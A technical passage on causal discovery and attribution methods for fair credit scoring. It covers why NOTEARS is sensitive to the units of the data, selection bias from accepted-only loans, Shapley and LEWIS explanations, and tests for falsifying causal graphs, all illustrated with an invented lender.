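NOTEARS comes from Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, the work that Nakao and colleagues cite for inferring a causal graph. It puts all possible arrows into one table of weights, W, with a row and a column for each of the d variables. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of variable i in a linear prediction of variable j, and zero means no arrow. With X as the table of n records, the problem is:

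minimise (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term adds up the squared errors of all the predictions. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights so that weak arrows drop out. The condition on h rules out loops. W∘W is the table with each weight squared, so that negative weights can't cancel positive ones. The exponential of this table adds up the products of squared weights along every route through the graph, counting longer routes less. The trace, tr, adds up the entries for routes that end where they started. In a graph without loops, the only such routes are the trivial ones of staying put, which contribute 1 for each variable, and subtracting d removes them.

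For two variables with weight a in one direction and b in the other, the formula becomes h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. If both weights are 0.5, h is about 0.063. If either weight is zero, h is zero.

This function is smooth, which was the paper's main advance. Earlier methods had to check for loops as they moved from one graph to the next, while NOTEARS can use standard optimisation software to solve the whole problem. The software solves it repeatedly with a growing penalty on h until h is almost zero, then deletes any weight below a chosen threshold. Zheng and colleagues implemented the method in about 50 lines of Python.

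Without the condition on h, the best fit within one of the lender's citizenship groups uses both directions. Each variable predicts the other with a weight of 0.5, and the unexplained variances add up to 3 + 3 = 6. The condition forces one weight to zero. If we leave out the sparsity penalty and the factor of one half, the loss for history → income is then 7, with 4 from history, which nothing predicts, and 3 from income. The loss for income → history is also 7.

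In other units the tie breaks, although nothing about the applicants has changed:

| Units | Squared error: history → income | Squared error: income → history | Variances multiplied: history → income | Variances multiplied: income → history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, hundreds of euros | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Months, hundreds of euros | 579 | 436 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| Years, tens of euros | 304 | 403 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

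Measured in months, history has a variance of 4 × 144 = 576, and leaving it unexplained adds far more squared error than leaving income unexplained. NOTEARS therefore draws income → history. With income in tens of euros, income has the larger variance and the arrow flips. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) gives the general rule that, for two variables, least squares always draws the arrow from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance. The difference in squared error between the two directions is the squared correlation times the difference between the variances, which for months is 0.25 × (576 − 4) = 143.

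This could easily happen with real loan data. In the American mortgage data in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, income averages 113.6 and the unpaid balance averages 210,454, so income is evidently in thousands of dollars and the balance in dollars. Given only these two columns, NOTEARS would draw income → balance. Converting income to dollars would reverse the arrow, because income would then have a standard deviation of about 760,000, at least before any trimming of extreme incomes, compared with 135,000 for the balance.

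The same thing happens with more than two variables. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, simulated a linear system of four variables and set the sparsity penalty to zero so that it could not cause any change. On the original data, NOTEARS came close to the true graph. After they rescaled every variable to the same variance, it reversed a true arrow. LiNGAM found the right arrows both times. As they gradually increased the scale of one variable, the NOTEARS graph changed from showing it as a cause of the others to showing it as an effect.

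NOTEARS had nevertheless done very well in its published tests. Reisach and colleagues traced this to how the test data were simulated. In a typical simulation, an effect inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance grows along the arrows. In their simulations, the variable at the start of a causal path had lower variance than the variable at the end in over 94% of cases, averaged over the graphs. A crude method that sorted the variables by variance and then ran regressions did as well as the leading algorithms. When the data were rescaled so that every variable had the same variance, NOTEARS no longer found the true graph.

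Rescaling every column to a variance of 1 stops the arrow from depending on the analyst's choice of units, and *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (2026), a finance paper, does it for this reason. But rescaling provides no sound basis for choosing the arrow's direction. In the lender's case, both directions then have a loss of 1 + 0.75, so the choice would depend on the software's starting point or rounding errors. Least squares does find the right direction when all the noise terms have equal variance, but rescaling conflicts with that condition. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) reports this objection, along with river measurements in which variance falls along the causal order, whereas in simulations it rises.

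Another remedy replaces the squared error with the likelihood, which depends on the product of the variances. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proves that for normal variables this score gives the same graph in any units. In the last two columns of the table, the two directions tie in every row. The likelihood therefore avoids the false answer but doesn't identify a true one, which is the correct result for the lender's records.

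If a credit graph comes from NOTEARS, its arrows between variables such as income, age and loan size need support from other evidence. A viewer should at least be able to find out what units the analyst used.

### A two-stage search on American mortgages

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* offers a recent example of the whole procedure on credit data. Its file has 9,195 mortgages from 2018 and ten variables: gender, credit score, income, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, unpaid balance, interest rate, loan purpose, number of borrowers and number of units in the property. The search runs as follows:

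1. PC-stable finds the lines, using tests of partial correlation at the 0.01 level.
2. A greedy search adds and removes arrows along those lines to improve the BIC. It fits a normal model to continuous variables and a Poisson model, the standard one for counts, to counted ones.
3. The arrows that the analysts fixed in advance stay in place throughout.
4. The whole search runs on 100 resampled versions of the file, and only arrows that appear in at least 60 of them survive.

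Combining the two kinds of algorithm is sensible because PC-stable greatly reduces the number of graphs the greedy search has to consider. But the 0.01 significance level still lets through very weak links. With 9,195 records, the test keeps a line for any partial correlation above about 0.027, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation. With a million records, it would keep lines for far weaker correlations. A line in such a graph is therefore good evidence that a link exists, but weaker evidence that the link is large enough to matter.

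The resampling guards against arrows that depend on which loans happened to be in the file, but it can't settle the direction of an arrow when two equivalent graphs have the same score. If the software breaks such ties by column order, the same arrow will appear in all 100 versions and look stable. If it breaks them at random, neither direction is likely to appear in 60 versions, and the link will be dropped from the graph even though every version contained it. The analysts' constraints have to settle the direction of these arrows.

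### Mixed columns, computed ratios and wrong codes

Most of these methods work best with continuous, roughly linear data, but a loan file mixes money amounts, counts, yes/no answers and categories. The mortgage file stores the category of loan purpose (a purchase or one of several kinds of refinancing) as numbers, and any correlation calculated from them would change if the purposes were numbered differently. Counts are also a problem. Mortgages in the file have 1.16 borrowers on average, and under a Poisson model with that average, 31% of loans would have no borrower.

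Errors of this kind can affect the direction of the arrows. Reversing an arrow between a count and a continuous variable changes which formula is fitted to each column, so the BIC may favour one direction because its formulas are less wrong, whatever the true direction is. Glymour and colleagues point out that direction is also hard to recover from discrete data, especially when the variables have few values, and that dividing a continuous variable into bands destroys some of the evidence of cause and effect. Lenders often divide age and income this way.

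Computed columns break the independence tests in a different way. If the invented lender's score, S = 10 + 2H + I, is added to its file, income is fixed among applicants with the same history and score, and a constant is independent of everything. PC would therefore conclude that citizenship and income are independent given history and score, and would delete the line between them. For the same reason, it would then delete the lines between citizenship and history and between citizenship and the score. Citizenship would end up with no lines, even though it accounts for a gap of 9.5 points in the file.

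*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) lists such deterministic relations among the reasons why faithfulness can fail. A debt-to-income ratio causes the same problem in a file that also contains debt and income. The mortgage file is less affected because it records neither total debt nor property value, so its other columns do not completely determine its two ratios. It is safest to leave computed columns out of the search and then add them to the graph with arrows from the columns used to calculate them.

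Wrong codes are harder to notice. German Credit, a public dataset that credit-scoring researchers have used for decades, had errors in the version that most of them downloaded. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, used a corrected version and warn that the faulty one has strongly influenced published results. A discovery algorithm does not detect such errors. If the file swaps the codes for yes and no in one column, every independence test gives the same result, so the graph looks the same, but anyone reading it draws the opposite conclusion about which group is at a disadvantage. If the file mixes up the codes of a variable with several categories, correlations that treat the codes as numbers also change.

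### Repayment is known only for accepted applicants

A graph that ends in repayment or default has to be learned from applicants who received a loan, because nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Leaving out the rejected applicants changes the links between the other variables, even if every remaining record is accurate.

Suppose that a long credit history and a high income are unrelated in some population, and that half of all applicants have each trait. The four possible combinations are then equally common. A lender that approves anyone with at least one trait rejects the quarter of applicants who have neither. The approved applicants form three equal groups: those with both traits, those with only the long history, and those with only the high income.

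Half of approved applicants with a high income have a long history, but all of those without a high income do, because otherwise they would have been rejected. The two traits therefore have a correlation of −0.5 among approved applicants, and PC would draw a line between them. An expert might even explain this line, for example by saying that high earners have less need to borrow early in life.

Selection can also hide a link that exists. Suppose the invented lender accepts only nationals who score above the nationals' average of 49.5. The correlation between history and income is 0.5 among all nationals but 0.09 among the accepted ones, because a national with a short history needs a high income to be accepted. With 500 accepted applicants, a test at the 0.01 level would usually delete the line between history and income, and with it the lender's true arrow from history to income.

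Spirtes and colleagues point out that selection bias, unlike chance variation, does not shrink as the sample grows. A larger file of accepted applicants therefore only makes the false link between the two traits look more certain. They also show that FCI still gives correct results under selection if its marks are reinterpreted, though the output is generally less informative. A link between two traits might then come from one trait affecting the other, a hidden common cause or the lender's approval rule.

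The mortgage graph has this weakness because its file contains only loans that lenders actually made, which are the source of the credit scores and repayment records. The paper treats high-risk borrowers as if they had been rejected, which it says is standard practice. It then uses the graph to work out how changing one attribute would affect others for applicants who miss the cut-off. But the graph was learned without data from applicants who were actually rejected, whose attributes may be linked differently.

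A lender can do better with its own files, because they include the attributes of everyone who applied. If the two-trait example includes the rejected quarter and has a column for the decision, PC finds that the traits are independent and that both are linked to the decision. Step 5 then draws an arrow from each trait into the decision, which matches how the lender decides. The lender can use all applications to learn the links among attributes and from attributes to the decision, and rely on accepted applicants only for the arrows into repayment. Its files still leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

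## Measuring influence, strength and direction

Once a graph has its arrows, the software usually marks how much each attribute and link matters. FairHIL, D-BIAS and Silva do this differently, and none of their marks shows an attribute's total effect on the credit decision.

### What the marks on the screen stand for

In FairHIL, by Nakao and colleagues, the size of a node shows its out-degree, the number of arrows that leave it. The thickness of a line shows the strength that the discovery algorithm gave the link, and clicking the line displays the number. Gold marks the attributes that the user has declared sensitive. When the user points at a node, the arrows leaving it turn blue. FairHIL has one view for past decisions and another for the credit model. In the model view, the depth of a node's colour shows the absolute value of the attribute's weight. A separate table lists an individual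 applicant's weights with their signs, using red bars for negative and blue for positive.

D-BIAS fits an equation at each node that has direct causes. Ghai and Mueller use linear regression for numeric nodes and a multinomial logit, which predicts the probability of each category, for categorical ones. The width of an arrow shows the size of its standardised coefficient, and its colour shows the sign, green for positive and red for negative. Orange lines have no direction yet. Grey arrows point into an attribute with more than two categories, for which no single coefficient exists. The program hides the numbers unless the user asks for them.

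*Silva*, by Yan, Gu and colleagues, marks nodes rather than arrows. An attribute turns dark green when the user declares it sensitive, the program can highlight its direct causes, and dashed outlines suggest which attributes to look at next. These marks only guide a search, so they can't mislead anyone about the size of an effect. But Silva also merges long chains of attributes into a single summary node, which may hide the mediators that a fairness question is about.

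### Node size and colour against total effects

The invented lender shows how much FairHIL's marks can differ from the effect on the score. The table gives each attribute's weight in the model, the number of arrows leaving it, and its total effect, first with the true arrow from history to income and then with that arrow reversed.

| Attribute | Weight in the model | Arrows out (history → income) | Total effect (history → income) | Arrows out (income → history) | Total effect (income → history) |
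|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 0 | 2 | 9.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Credit history (years) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Income (hundreds of euros) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Out-degree counts arrows regardless of the size of their effects or where they lead. With the true arrow, citizenship and history have nodes of equal size, although becoming a national adds 9.5 points and an extra year of history adds only 2.5. An attribute with five arrows into columns the model doesn't use would have the largest node but no effect on the score.

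Reversing the arrow makes income's node larger and history's smaller, though the records and the model stay the same. NOTEARS reverses this arrow when history is measured in months instead of years, so a change of units could change which attribute looks more influential.

The weights are the same under both graphs because they describe only the model's formula. An applicant who wants to know whether to wait a year or look for a better-paid job needs the total effects, which depend on the arrow. Citizenship would be the palest node in FairHIL's model view, since its weight is zero.

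In FairHIL's table for individual applicants, the depth of a bar's colour shows the attribute's value multiplied by its weight. The average non-national gets 22 for income and 8 for history, so income looks almost three times as important because incomes are larger numbers than histories. Nearly every applicant would get the same ranking unless the analyst centred the columns first. The usual remedy is to measure each value from its average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that, for a linear model, SHAP (the family of methods that includes TreeSHAP) scores an attribute by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If half the applicants are nationals, the average history is 5.5 years and the average income is 23.75. The average non-national then gets −3 for history and −1.75 for income, which puts history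 first.

### Line thickness depends on units and on who applies

The thickness of a line in a causal graph often shows the size of a regression coefficient, which changes with the units of the variables. A standardised coefficient avoids this by measuring both variables in standard deviations, but it depends on how much those variables vary among the applicants.

| Arrow | Years, hundreds of euros | Months, euros | Standardised, half are nationals | Standardised, one in ten is a national |
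|---|---|---|---|---|
| citizenship → history | 3 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| citizenship → income | 2 | 200 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| history → income | 0.5 | 4.17 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| history → score | 2 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| income → score | 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The thickest line is citizenship → history when history is measured in years, citizenship → income when history is in months and income in euros, and history → score when the coefficients are standardised. Standardised coefficients, which D-BIAS uses, are the best of these for a display because the picture no longer depends on the units of the data. They still have a drawback when the subject is discrimination. In a population where only one applicant in ten is a national, the line from citizenship to history is a third thinner, although being a national still adds exactly three years of history. A large disadvantage to a small minority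 can therefore appear as a thin line, which D-BIAS's slider can hide because it removes arrows below a chosen strength.

The lines are also hard to combine, because a viewer can't multiply thicknesses along a path by eye. Even the correct product isn't a change in the probability of approval if the last node is a yes/no decision with a logit equation. A logit coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a 50% chance of approval to 67% but a 90% chance only to 95%.

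### Two meanings of direction

"Direction" can mean which of two variables is the cause, shown by an arrowhead, or whether the cause raises or lowers the effect, shown by a plus or minus sign. People who discuss a graph easily confuse the two meanings.

Line thickness doesn't show a coefficient's sign, so −2 and +2 look identical. This matters most when effects oppose each other. In the earlier variant of the example, lower pay for nationals exactly cancels the gain from their longer histories. Citizenship has thick lines to both history and income, but no net effect on income. A viewer who saw only thickness would conclude that citizenship strongly affects income.

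Colour can show an arrow's sign, as it does in D-BIAS, provided each colour has only one meaning. In FairHIL, blue stands for an outgoing arrow in the graph, a positive weight in the applicant table, and an accepted application in the chart that compares applicants. Readers also need to know the reference category to interpret a sign. If the invented lender coded non-nationals as 1 instead of nationals, the arrow from citizenship to history would change from +3 to −3 and from green to red, even though nobody's circumstances had changed.

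Some effects are positive over part of a variable's range and negative over another. Loan officers in the FairHIL workshops said that young people often lack a credit history and that lenders may see older people as a risk when repayment takes many years. If the chance of approval rises with age and then falls, a straight line fitted to it may have a slope near zero. D-BIAS would then draw a thin arrow from age, or hide it, even though age affects approval for both young and old applicants.

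### Dividing one applicant's score among attributes

Several methods join the graph to the trained model and work out effects on an individual's score. Most of them build on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it shares the gains of a joint project among the people who took part. To explain a score, the software treats the attributes as the participants. It starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's attributes one at a time, and credits each with the change that follows. The credit depends on the order, so the software averages over all orders:

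φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of attributes, S is any set of attributes without i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the attributes in S are known. The credits always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that the exact calculation covers every possible set of attributes. With 26 attributes there are 67 million sets, so programs sample the sets or use shortcuts.

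The versions differ in what they assume about the attributes not yet revealed. The marginal version leaves them at their usual spread, whatever else is known. The conditional version predicts them from the known ones, using correlations. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a causal version in which the known attributes are set by intervention and their effects respond:

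v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where f is the model and "do" marks an intervention. An asymmetric version uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

A non-national at the invented lender has 2 years of history and an income of 2,000 euros a month. The score is 10 + 4 + 20 = 34, which is 6 below the non-national average of 40. If history causes income and the software reveals history first, setting history to 2 years lowers the expected income points from 22 to 21. The expected score is then 35, so history gets −5. Revealing income brings the score to 34, so income gets −1. If the software reveals income first, history stays at its average of 4 years, so income gets −2 and history then gets −4. Averaging the two orders gives −4.5 for history and −1.5 for income.

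| Version | What it needs from the graph | History and income, if history → income | History and income, if income → history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | nothing | −4 and −2 | −4 and −2 |
| Conditional | nothing | −3.5 and −2.5 | −3.5 and −2.5 |
| Causal | the causal order, and which links come from hidden common causes | −4.5 and −1.5 | −3 and −3 |
| Asymmetric | the causal order | −5 and −1 | −2 and −4 |

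Every row adds up to −6, so the sum doesn't test whether the graph is right. If family wealth accounted for the whole link between history and income, the causal version would agree with the marginal one, because setting history would then not change income. Heskes and colleagues make the same comparison for two attributes and four causal structures that produce data with the same correlation. The marginal and conditional versions each give the same answer for all four. The analyst can compute the causal version without knowing every arrow, by grouping attributes whose order is unknown, but must still decide whether the links inside a group come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence.

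The choice of version matters even more for a protected attribute. The average non-national scores 40, which is 4.75 below the average for all applicants. When citizenship is added as an input with weight zero, the marginal version attributes none of this gap to it, and splits the gap into −3 for history and −1.75 for income. The causal version attributes −2.25 to citizenship, −1.75 to history and −0.75 to income. The asymmetric version attributes the whole −4.75 to citizenship, because the other two values are what one would expect for a non-national. Any report of the "contribution of citizenship" to a score should therefore state which version was used.

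Heskes and colleagues think the asymmetric version may be preferable where there is a clear order in time, as with citizenship at birth. But they also show that adding an arrow of zero strength can change its results. Suppose a model gives a 12-point bonus to applicants who have both a long history and a high income, that half of all applicants have each trait, and that the traits are unrelated. The average bonus is 3, so an applicant with both traits is 9 points above it, and each trait should get 4.5. If the analyst draws an arrow from history to income and estimates its strength as zero, the asymmetric version gives history 3 and income 6. As the lender's example showed, an unnecessary arrow does little harm to estimated coefficients, but here it shifts 1.5 points from history to income.

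Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also object to the symmetric causal version, because some of its orders set an effect before its cause. For example, an order may set an applicant's income to low while their history is still average, even though the low income may be partly due to a short history. In their view, income then gets credit for influence that came from history. Heskes and colleagues defend such orders because people judge causes by imagining different scenarios. The lender's records can't settle this disagreement, since it is about what an explanation should do.

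### Giving the credit to arrows

A display with thick and thin arrows needs a number for each arrow, and two methods provide one in points of the applicant's score. Shapley Flow treats the gap as flowing through the graph from causes to the score. For the applicant who scored 34, −4 passes from history straight to the score, −1 passes from history to income, and −2 passes from income to the score. These add up to −7 because the −1 from history is counted again in the −2 from income. The two arrows into the score add up to −6, which is the correct total, so the numbers should be added at only one stage of the flow at a time.

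Only half of the −2 leaving income came from history. The other half is specific to the applicant, who earns 2,000 euros, while people with 2 years of history earn 2,100 on average. According to Sun and colleagues, Shapley Flow assumes that only attributes without incoming arrows contribute anything of their own, so the analyst would need to add a node for the unexplained part of income to make the flow balance.

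Their own method, DAG-SHAP, reveals arrows instead of attributes. Revealing an arrow means that the applicant's actual value travels along it, while the other arrows out of the same attribute still carry typical values. Arrows into an attribute must come before the arrows out of it. The credit of an arrow e is

Ψ(e) = average over allowed orders of { E[ f | do(arrows up to and including e) ] − E[ f | do(arrows before e) ] }

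and an attribute's credit is the sum over its outgoing arrows. In effect this replaces out-degree, which counts the arrows, with a total of what they carry. For the same applicant the arrows get −4 (history → score), −1 (history → income) and −1 (income → score). History's total is −5 and income's is −1.

These are the asymmetric version's figures. The two methods agree whenever the score is a plain sum, but differ when attributes interact. In the bonus example, an arrow of zero strength from history to income leaves three allowed orders, and DAG-SHAP gives history 4 and income 5. That is closer to an even split than 3 and 6, but the arrow still affects the result despite its zero strength.

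Sun and colleagues report much smaller errors for DAG-SHAP than for other methods. On a simulated system of four attributes and a neural network, DAG-SHAP's average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for the marginal version and 78.92 for the asymmetric one. On the public dataset about earnings above $50,000, it was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the causal version. Nobody can observe the true division of credit among the attributes, so the benchmark came from splitting each attribute into copies, each with one outgoing arrow, and applying the asymmetric method to the copies. The errors measure departure from the principle behind DAG-SHAP, so they give a reader who prefers the symmetric version no reason to switch.

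DAG-SHAP also requires more from the graph than any Shapley version in the table, because it needs all the arrows and a model that predicts each attribute from its direct causes. In a test with 100 attributes and 200 arrows, a sample of 128 orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 processor threads. That is practical for a disputed application, but it is a lot of computation to repeat for every application a bank receives.

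### The chance that a change would reverse the decision

Points are of limited use to an applicant who was simply rejected. LEWIS, from Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, expresses influence as the probability that a different value would have reversed the decision. It compares a higher value x of an attribute with a lower value x′:

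- Necessity = P(rejected if the attribute were x′, given that it is x and the applicant was approved)
- Sufficiency = P(approved if the attribute were x, given that it is x′ and the applicant was rejected)
- Necessity and sufficiency = P(approved if the attribute were x, and rejected if it were x′)

Calculating these directly would take the structural equations and everyone's noise terms, which no lender has. LEWIS gets by with the graph, the records and the model's decisions, on two conditions. The first is that the graph identifies a set of variables C to hold fixed, so that no common cause distorts the comparison. The second is monotonicity, which means that raising the attribute never turns an approval into a rejection. The sufficiency score is then

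[ Σ over c of P(approved | c, x) P(c | x′) − P(approved | x′) ] / P(rejected | x′)

Suppose the invented lender approves scores of 45 or more. The sufficiency score here is the share of rejected non-nationals with 4 years of history who would have been approved with 7. If history causes income, the extra years would also raise their income, so the calculation does not hold income fixed, and the sufficiency score is 0.93. If income causes history, the extra years would not change their income, so the calculation holds it fixed, and the score falls to 0.72. Both figures come from the same records and the same model, so only the direction of the arrow determines whether 7 or 28 out of 100 such applicants would still be rejected.

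Monotonicity is plausible for income but doubtful for age, given what the loan officers said. Without it, the graph and the records give only a range for each score. Galhotra and colleagues tested how much violating monotonicity distorts the scores, using synthetic credit data in which a higher age could either help or hurt an applicant. The scores stayed within 5% of the true ones as long as the measured violation was below 0.25, and the ranking of attributes did not change.

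On German Credit, the applicant's current account status and credit history had nearly perfect sufficiency scores and low necessity scores. Galhotra and colleagues explain that improving either one can often turn a rejection into an approval, while approved applicants usually have several things in their favour and would still be approved without one of them. A plain ranking of features can't show this difference. On the synthetic data, where the scores could be checked against the truth, SHAP gave age and sex almost no importance because they acted only through account status and savings, whereas LEWIS picked up their influence.

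LEWIS's overall scores look more decisive than they are because LEWIS reports each attribute's largest score over all pairs of values. That score tends to come from comparing the lowest band with the highest, so a score near 1 may describe a change that no applicant could make.

### One score under five causal structures

Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, measured how much LEWIS's necessity-and-sufficiency score depends on the graph. They generated data from five structures with two attributes, X and Z, and an outcome, Y. In each run, they generated 5,000 records, divided each variable into 10 bands, and trained CatBoost, a tree-based classifier, on the result. The figures are averages over 100 runs, for linear equations and for equations with squared terms.

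| Structure | Linear: X | Linear: Z | Squares: X | Squares: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z each cause Y separately | 0.367 | 0.999 | 0.377 | 0.945 |
| X causes Z, which causes Y | 0.498 | 0.999 | 0.556 | 0.999 |
| X causes both Z and Y, and Z causes Y | 0.999 | 0.325 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| X is unrelated to Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z causes both X and Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

PC can't distinguish the chain, where X causes Z and Z causes Y, from the fork, where Z causes both X and Y, because the two graphs are equivalent. Yet the score of X is about 0.5 in the chain and zero in the fork. If X were credit history, Z income and Y the credit decision, an analyst who used the chain when the fork was correct could tell an applicant that credit history is worth building up when it has no influence on the decision.

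The table also shows that the score is coarse. In the first structure, Z's coefficient is 1.5 and X's is 1, but Z scores nearly three times as high. Most of the large values are at or near the maximum of 1, so the score is much better at identifying which attributes matter than at ranking them.

Takahashi and colleagues then tested whether a discovered graph could replace a known one. They simulated eight variables and compared the scores from several algorithms' graphs with the true scores. With linear equations and uniform noise, the average error was 0.003 using DirectLiNGAM's graph, compared with 0.171 when LEWIS had no graph and treated every correlation as an effect. Uniform noise suits DirectLiNGAM, however. With normal noise, its error was 0.361 and that of NOTEARS was 0.416, both worse than the 0.191 with no graph.

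With normal noise, PC had an error of 0.009 or 0.101 when given the rule that the outcome causes nothing. The two figures differ because PC leaves some lines without arrowheads, so its graph can be completed in more than one way. The completed graph that best matched the true ranking gave the lower error, and the worst match gave the higher one. A lender doesn't know the true ranking, so it should expect an error between the two. Using a wrong graph can therefore be worse than using none, but one piece of background knowledge can help a good deal.

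Takahashi and colleagues also applied the method to 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank, a Japanese regional bank, with a model that predicted whether each firm's credit rating was high or low. The attributes were industry, capital stock, number of employees, annual sales, and total liabilities and equity. They assumed that industry influences all the others and used DirectLiNGAM to estimate the causal structure among the other four. Industry got the highest score and capital stock the second highest, because both affect the rating through other attributes as well as directly. Without the graph, the scores were lower, and capital stock's fell most.

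This is useful evidence that the graph changes a real bank's explanations, but weaker evidence that it improves them. Takahashi and colleagues judged the arrows by whether they agreed with existing business knowledge. One arrow runs from capital stock to total liabilities and equity, a balance-sheet total that includes capital by definition, so this arrow represents arithmetic. They also cut each skewed variable into ten bands of equal size, which removes the original shape of the data and may bend the straight-line relations that DirectLiNGAM relies on.

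Later work has carried the same idea over to Shapley values. *Causal SHAP* (2025) takes a graph from causal discovery and multiplies each attribute's Shapley terms by

γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ |Wⱼ|

where Wᵢ is the attribute's total effect on the target, and then rescales the credits so that they add up. An attribute with no path to the target gets nothing, which removes credit that rests on correlation alone. But total effects have units. For the invented lender, γ gives history 71% of the weight when the records are in years and 17% when they are in months, unless the analyst standardises the columns first. An attribute whose effects along two paths cancel also gets zero, even if it strongly affects the score along each.

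## Testing whether the graph can be trusted

Most of these measures depend on the graph, so its arrows need testing too. The lender can test an arrow into the score as often as it likes, because that arrow describes the credit model. Arrows between attributes are harder to test, and most tests of them can refute a graph but not confirm it.

### Arrows into the score

To test an arrow into the score, an analyst changes one input, holds the others fixed and reads off the new score. At the invented lender, an applicant with 4 years of history and an income of 22 scores 40. Entering 5 years instead of 4 gives 42, so the model uses history, at 2 points a year. Entering an income of 23 gives 41. If the form has a box for citizenship, ticking it leaves the score at 40. These results are exact because they involve no sampling or assumptions about applicants.

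One applicant is enough here because the model is linear. The model that adds 12 points for a long history combined with a high income is harder to test. For an applicant with neither, lengthening only the history or raising only the income leaves the score unchanged, although the model uses both. A changed score therefore proves that the model uses an input, but an unchanged score doesn't show that the input has no effect for other applicants. The analyst should repeat the queries on many real applications or inspect the model itself. In a model made of decision trees, for example, an attribute that no tree splits on cannot affect the score.

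Queries can't test any arrow between attributes. Every query would return the same score even if the rival equations were true and income lengthened history. Each path from citizenship to the score starts with one of these arrows, so even a complete set of queries can't show how the 9.5-point gap arises.

### Independences that the graph implies

To check the arrows between attributes, analysts usually start by testing the lender's records for each independence that the graph's missing arrows imply.

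If an expert again forgets the arrow from citizenship to income, the graph implies that nationals and non-nationals with equally long histories earn the same on average. In the lender's records, their average incomes differ by 200 euros a month, which is a partial correlation of 0.42 if half the applicants are nationals. A hundred records would almost always be enough to refute the graph.

Independence tests cannot detect a reversed arrow between history and income. The true graph and the reversed one are equivalent, and neither implies any independence among citizenship, history and income. The only arrow missing from the joined graph is the one from citizenship to the score, and the independence it implies always holds because applicants with the same history and income get the same score. A report that the lender's graph had passed every independence test would therefore be true, but it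 would give no reason to trust the graph. Such a report should also give the number of independences that the graph implies among attributes, which here is zero.

Larger graphs usually imply many independences, and even good graphs fail some of the tests. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) reports failure rates for three graphs that specialists accept or that engineers derived from a system's design. Tests at the 5% level should reject about 5% of true independences by chance. They rejected 8% of the implied independences for a graph of 11 proteins and other molecules in human cells, 22% for 39 services in a cloud application, and 50% for six attributes of cars. Such failures can come from hidden common causes, from tests that reject too often, or, in a large loan file, from tests that detect dependences too small to matter.

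### Shuffled graphs and unusual events

Eulig and colleagues propose comparing the graph with shuffled versions of itself. Each version keeps the pattern of arrows but assigns the variable names to the nodes at random. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs that fail no more independence tests than the original does. If the share is 5% or less, the graph fits the records better than chance.

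The method also checks whether the test can work at all by computing the share of shuffled graphs that imply exactly the same independences as the original. For the lender's three attributes, all six arrangements of the names imply none, so the share is 100%. The four-variable graph from the explanation of PC, in which region and years in the job affect income and income affects loan size, implies some. But region and years in the job can trade places without changing them, so 2 of the 24 arrangements match the original. That is 8.3%, so even perfect records could not bring the p-value below 5%. The test needs more variables than that, and a typical loan file has enough. The calculation took about a minute and a half for graphs with 50 variables.

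This test is harder to pass than it sounds. Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew the arrows among four fifths of the variables and guessed the rest, and on average these experts' graphs failed on all three real datasets. On the protein data, NOTEARS's graphs were also no better than random ones, while LiNGAM's passed. A pass is weaker evidence for a graph that an algorithm learned from the records used to test it. PC, for instance, deletes lines where the records show independence, so those independences cannot then count as evidence for its graph.

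A graph can beat random graphs and still be wrong. The graph of cars passed that comparison although half of its implied independences failed. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) proposes a stricter test based on the fact that a mildly unusual cause rarely produces a very unusual effect. When something is known to have disturbed one variable, the analyst checks whether every other variable took a value that was plausible given its direct causes in the graph. A single event can be enough to reject a graph.

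This test can check the arrow that independence tests cannot. Suppose again that the credit bureau starts to count accounts held abroad, which lengthens one non-national's recorded history to 14 years, and that the person's income later settles at 27. The lender's true graph predicts this income, since 20 + 0.5 × 14 = 27. Under the reversed graph, history doesn't affect income, so the person's income should still follow a distribution with an average of 22 and a standard deviation of 2. The chance of a value at least as far from the average as 27 is then about 1 in 80. This calculation is valid only if the analyst chose the person because of the bureau's change. If the analyst instead searched the files for someone with a surprising income, the test would reject correct graphs far too often.

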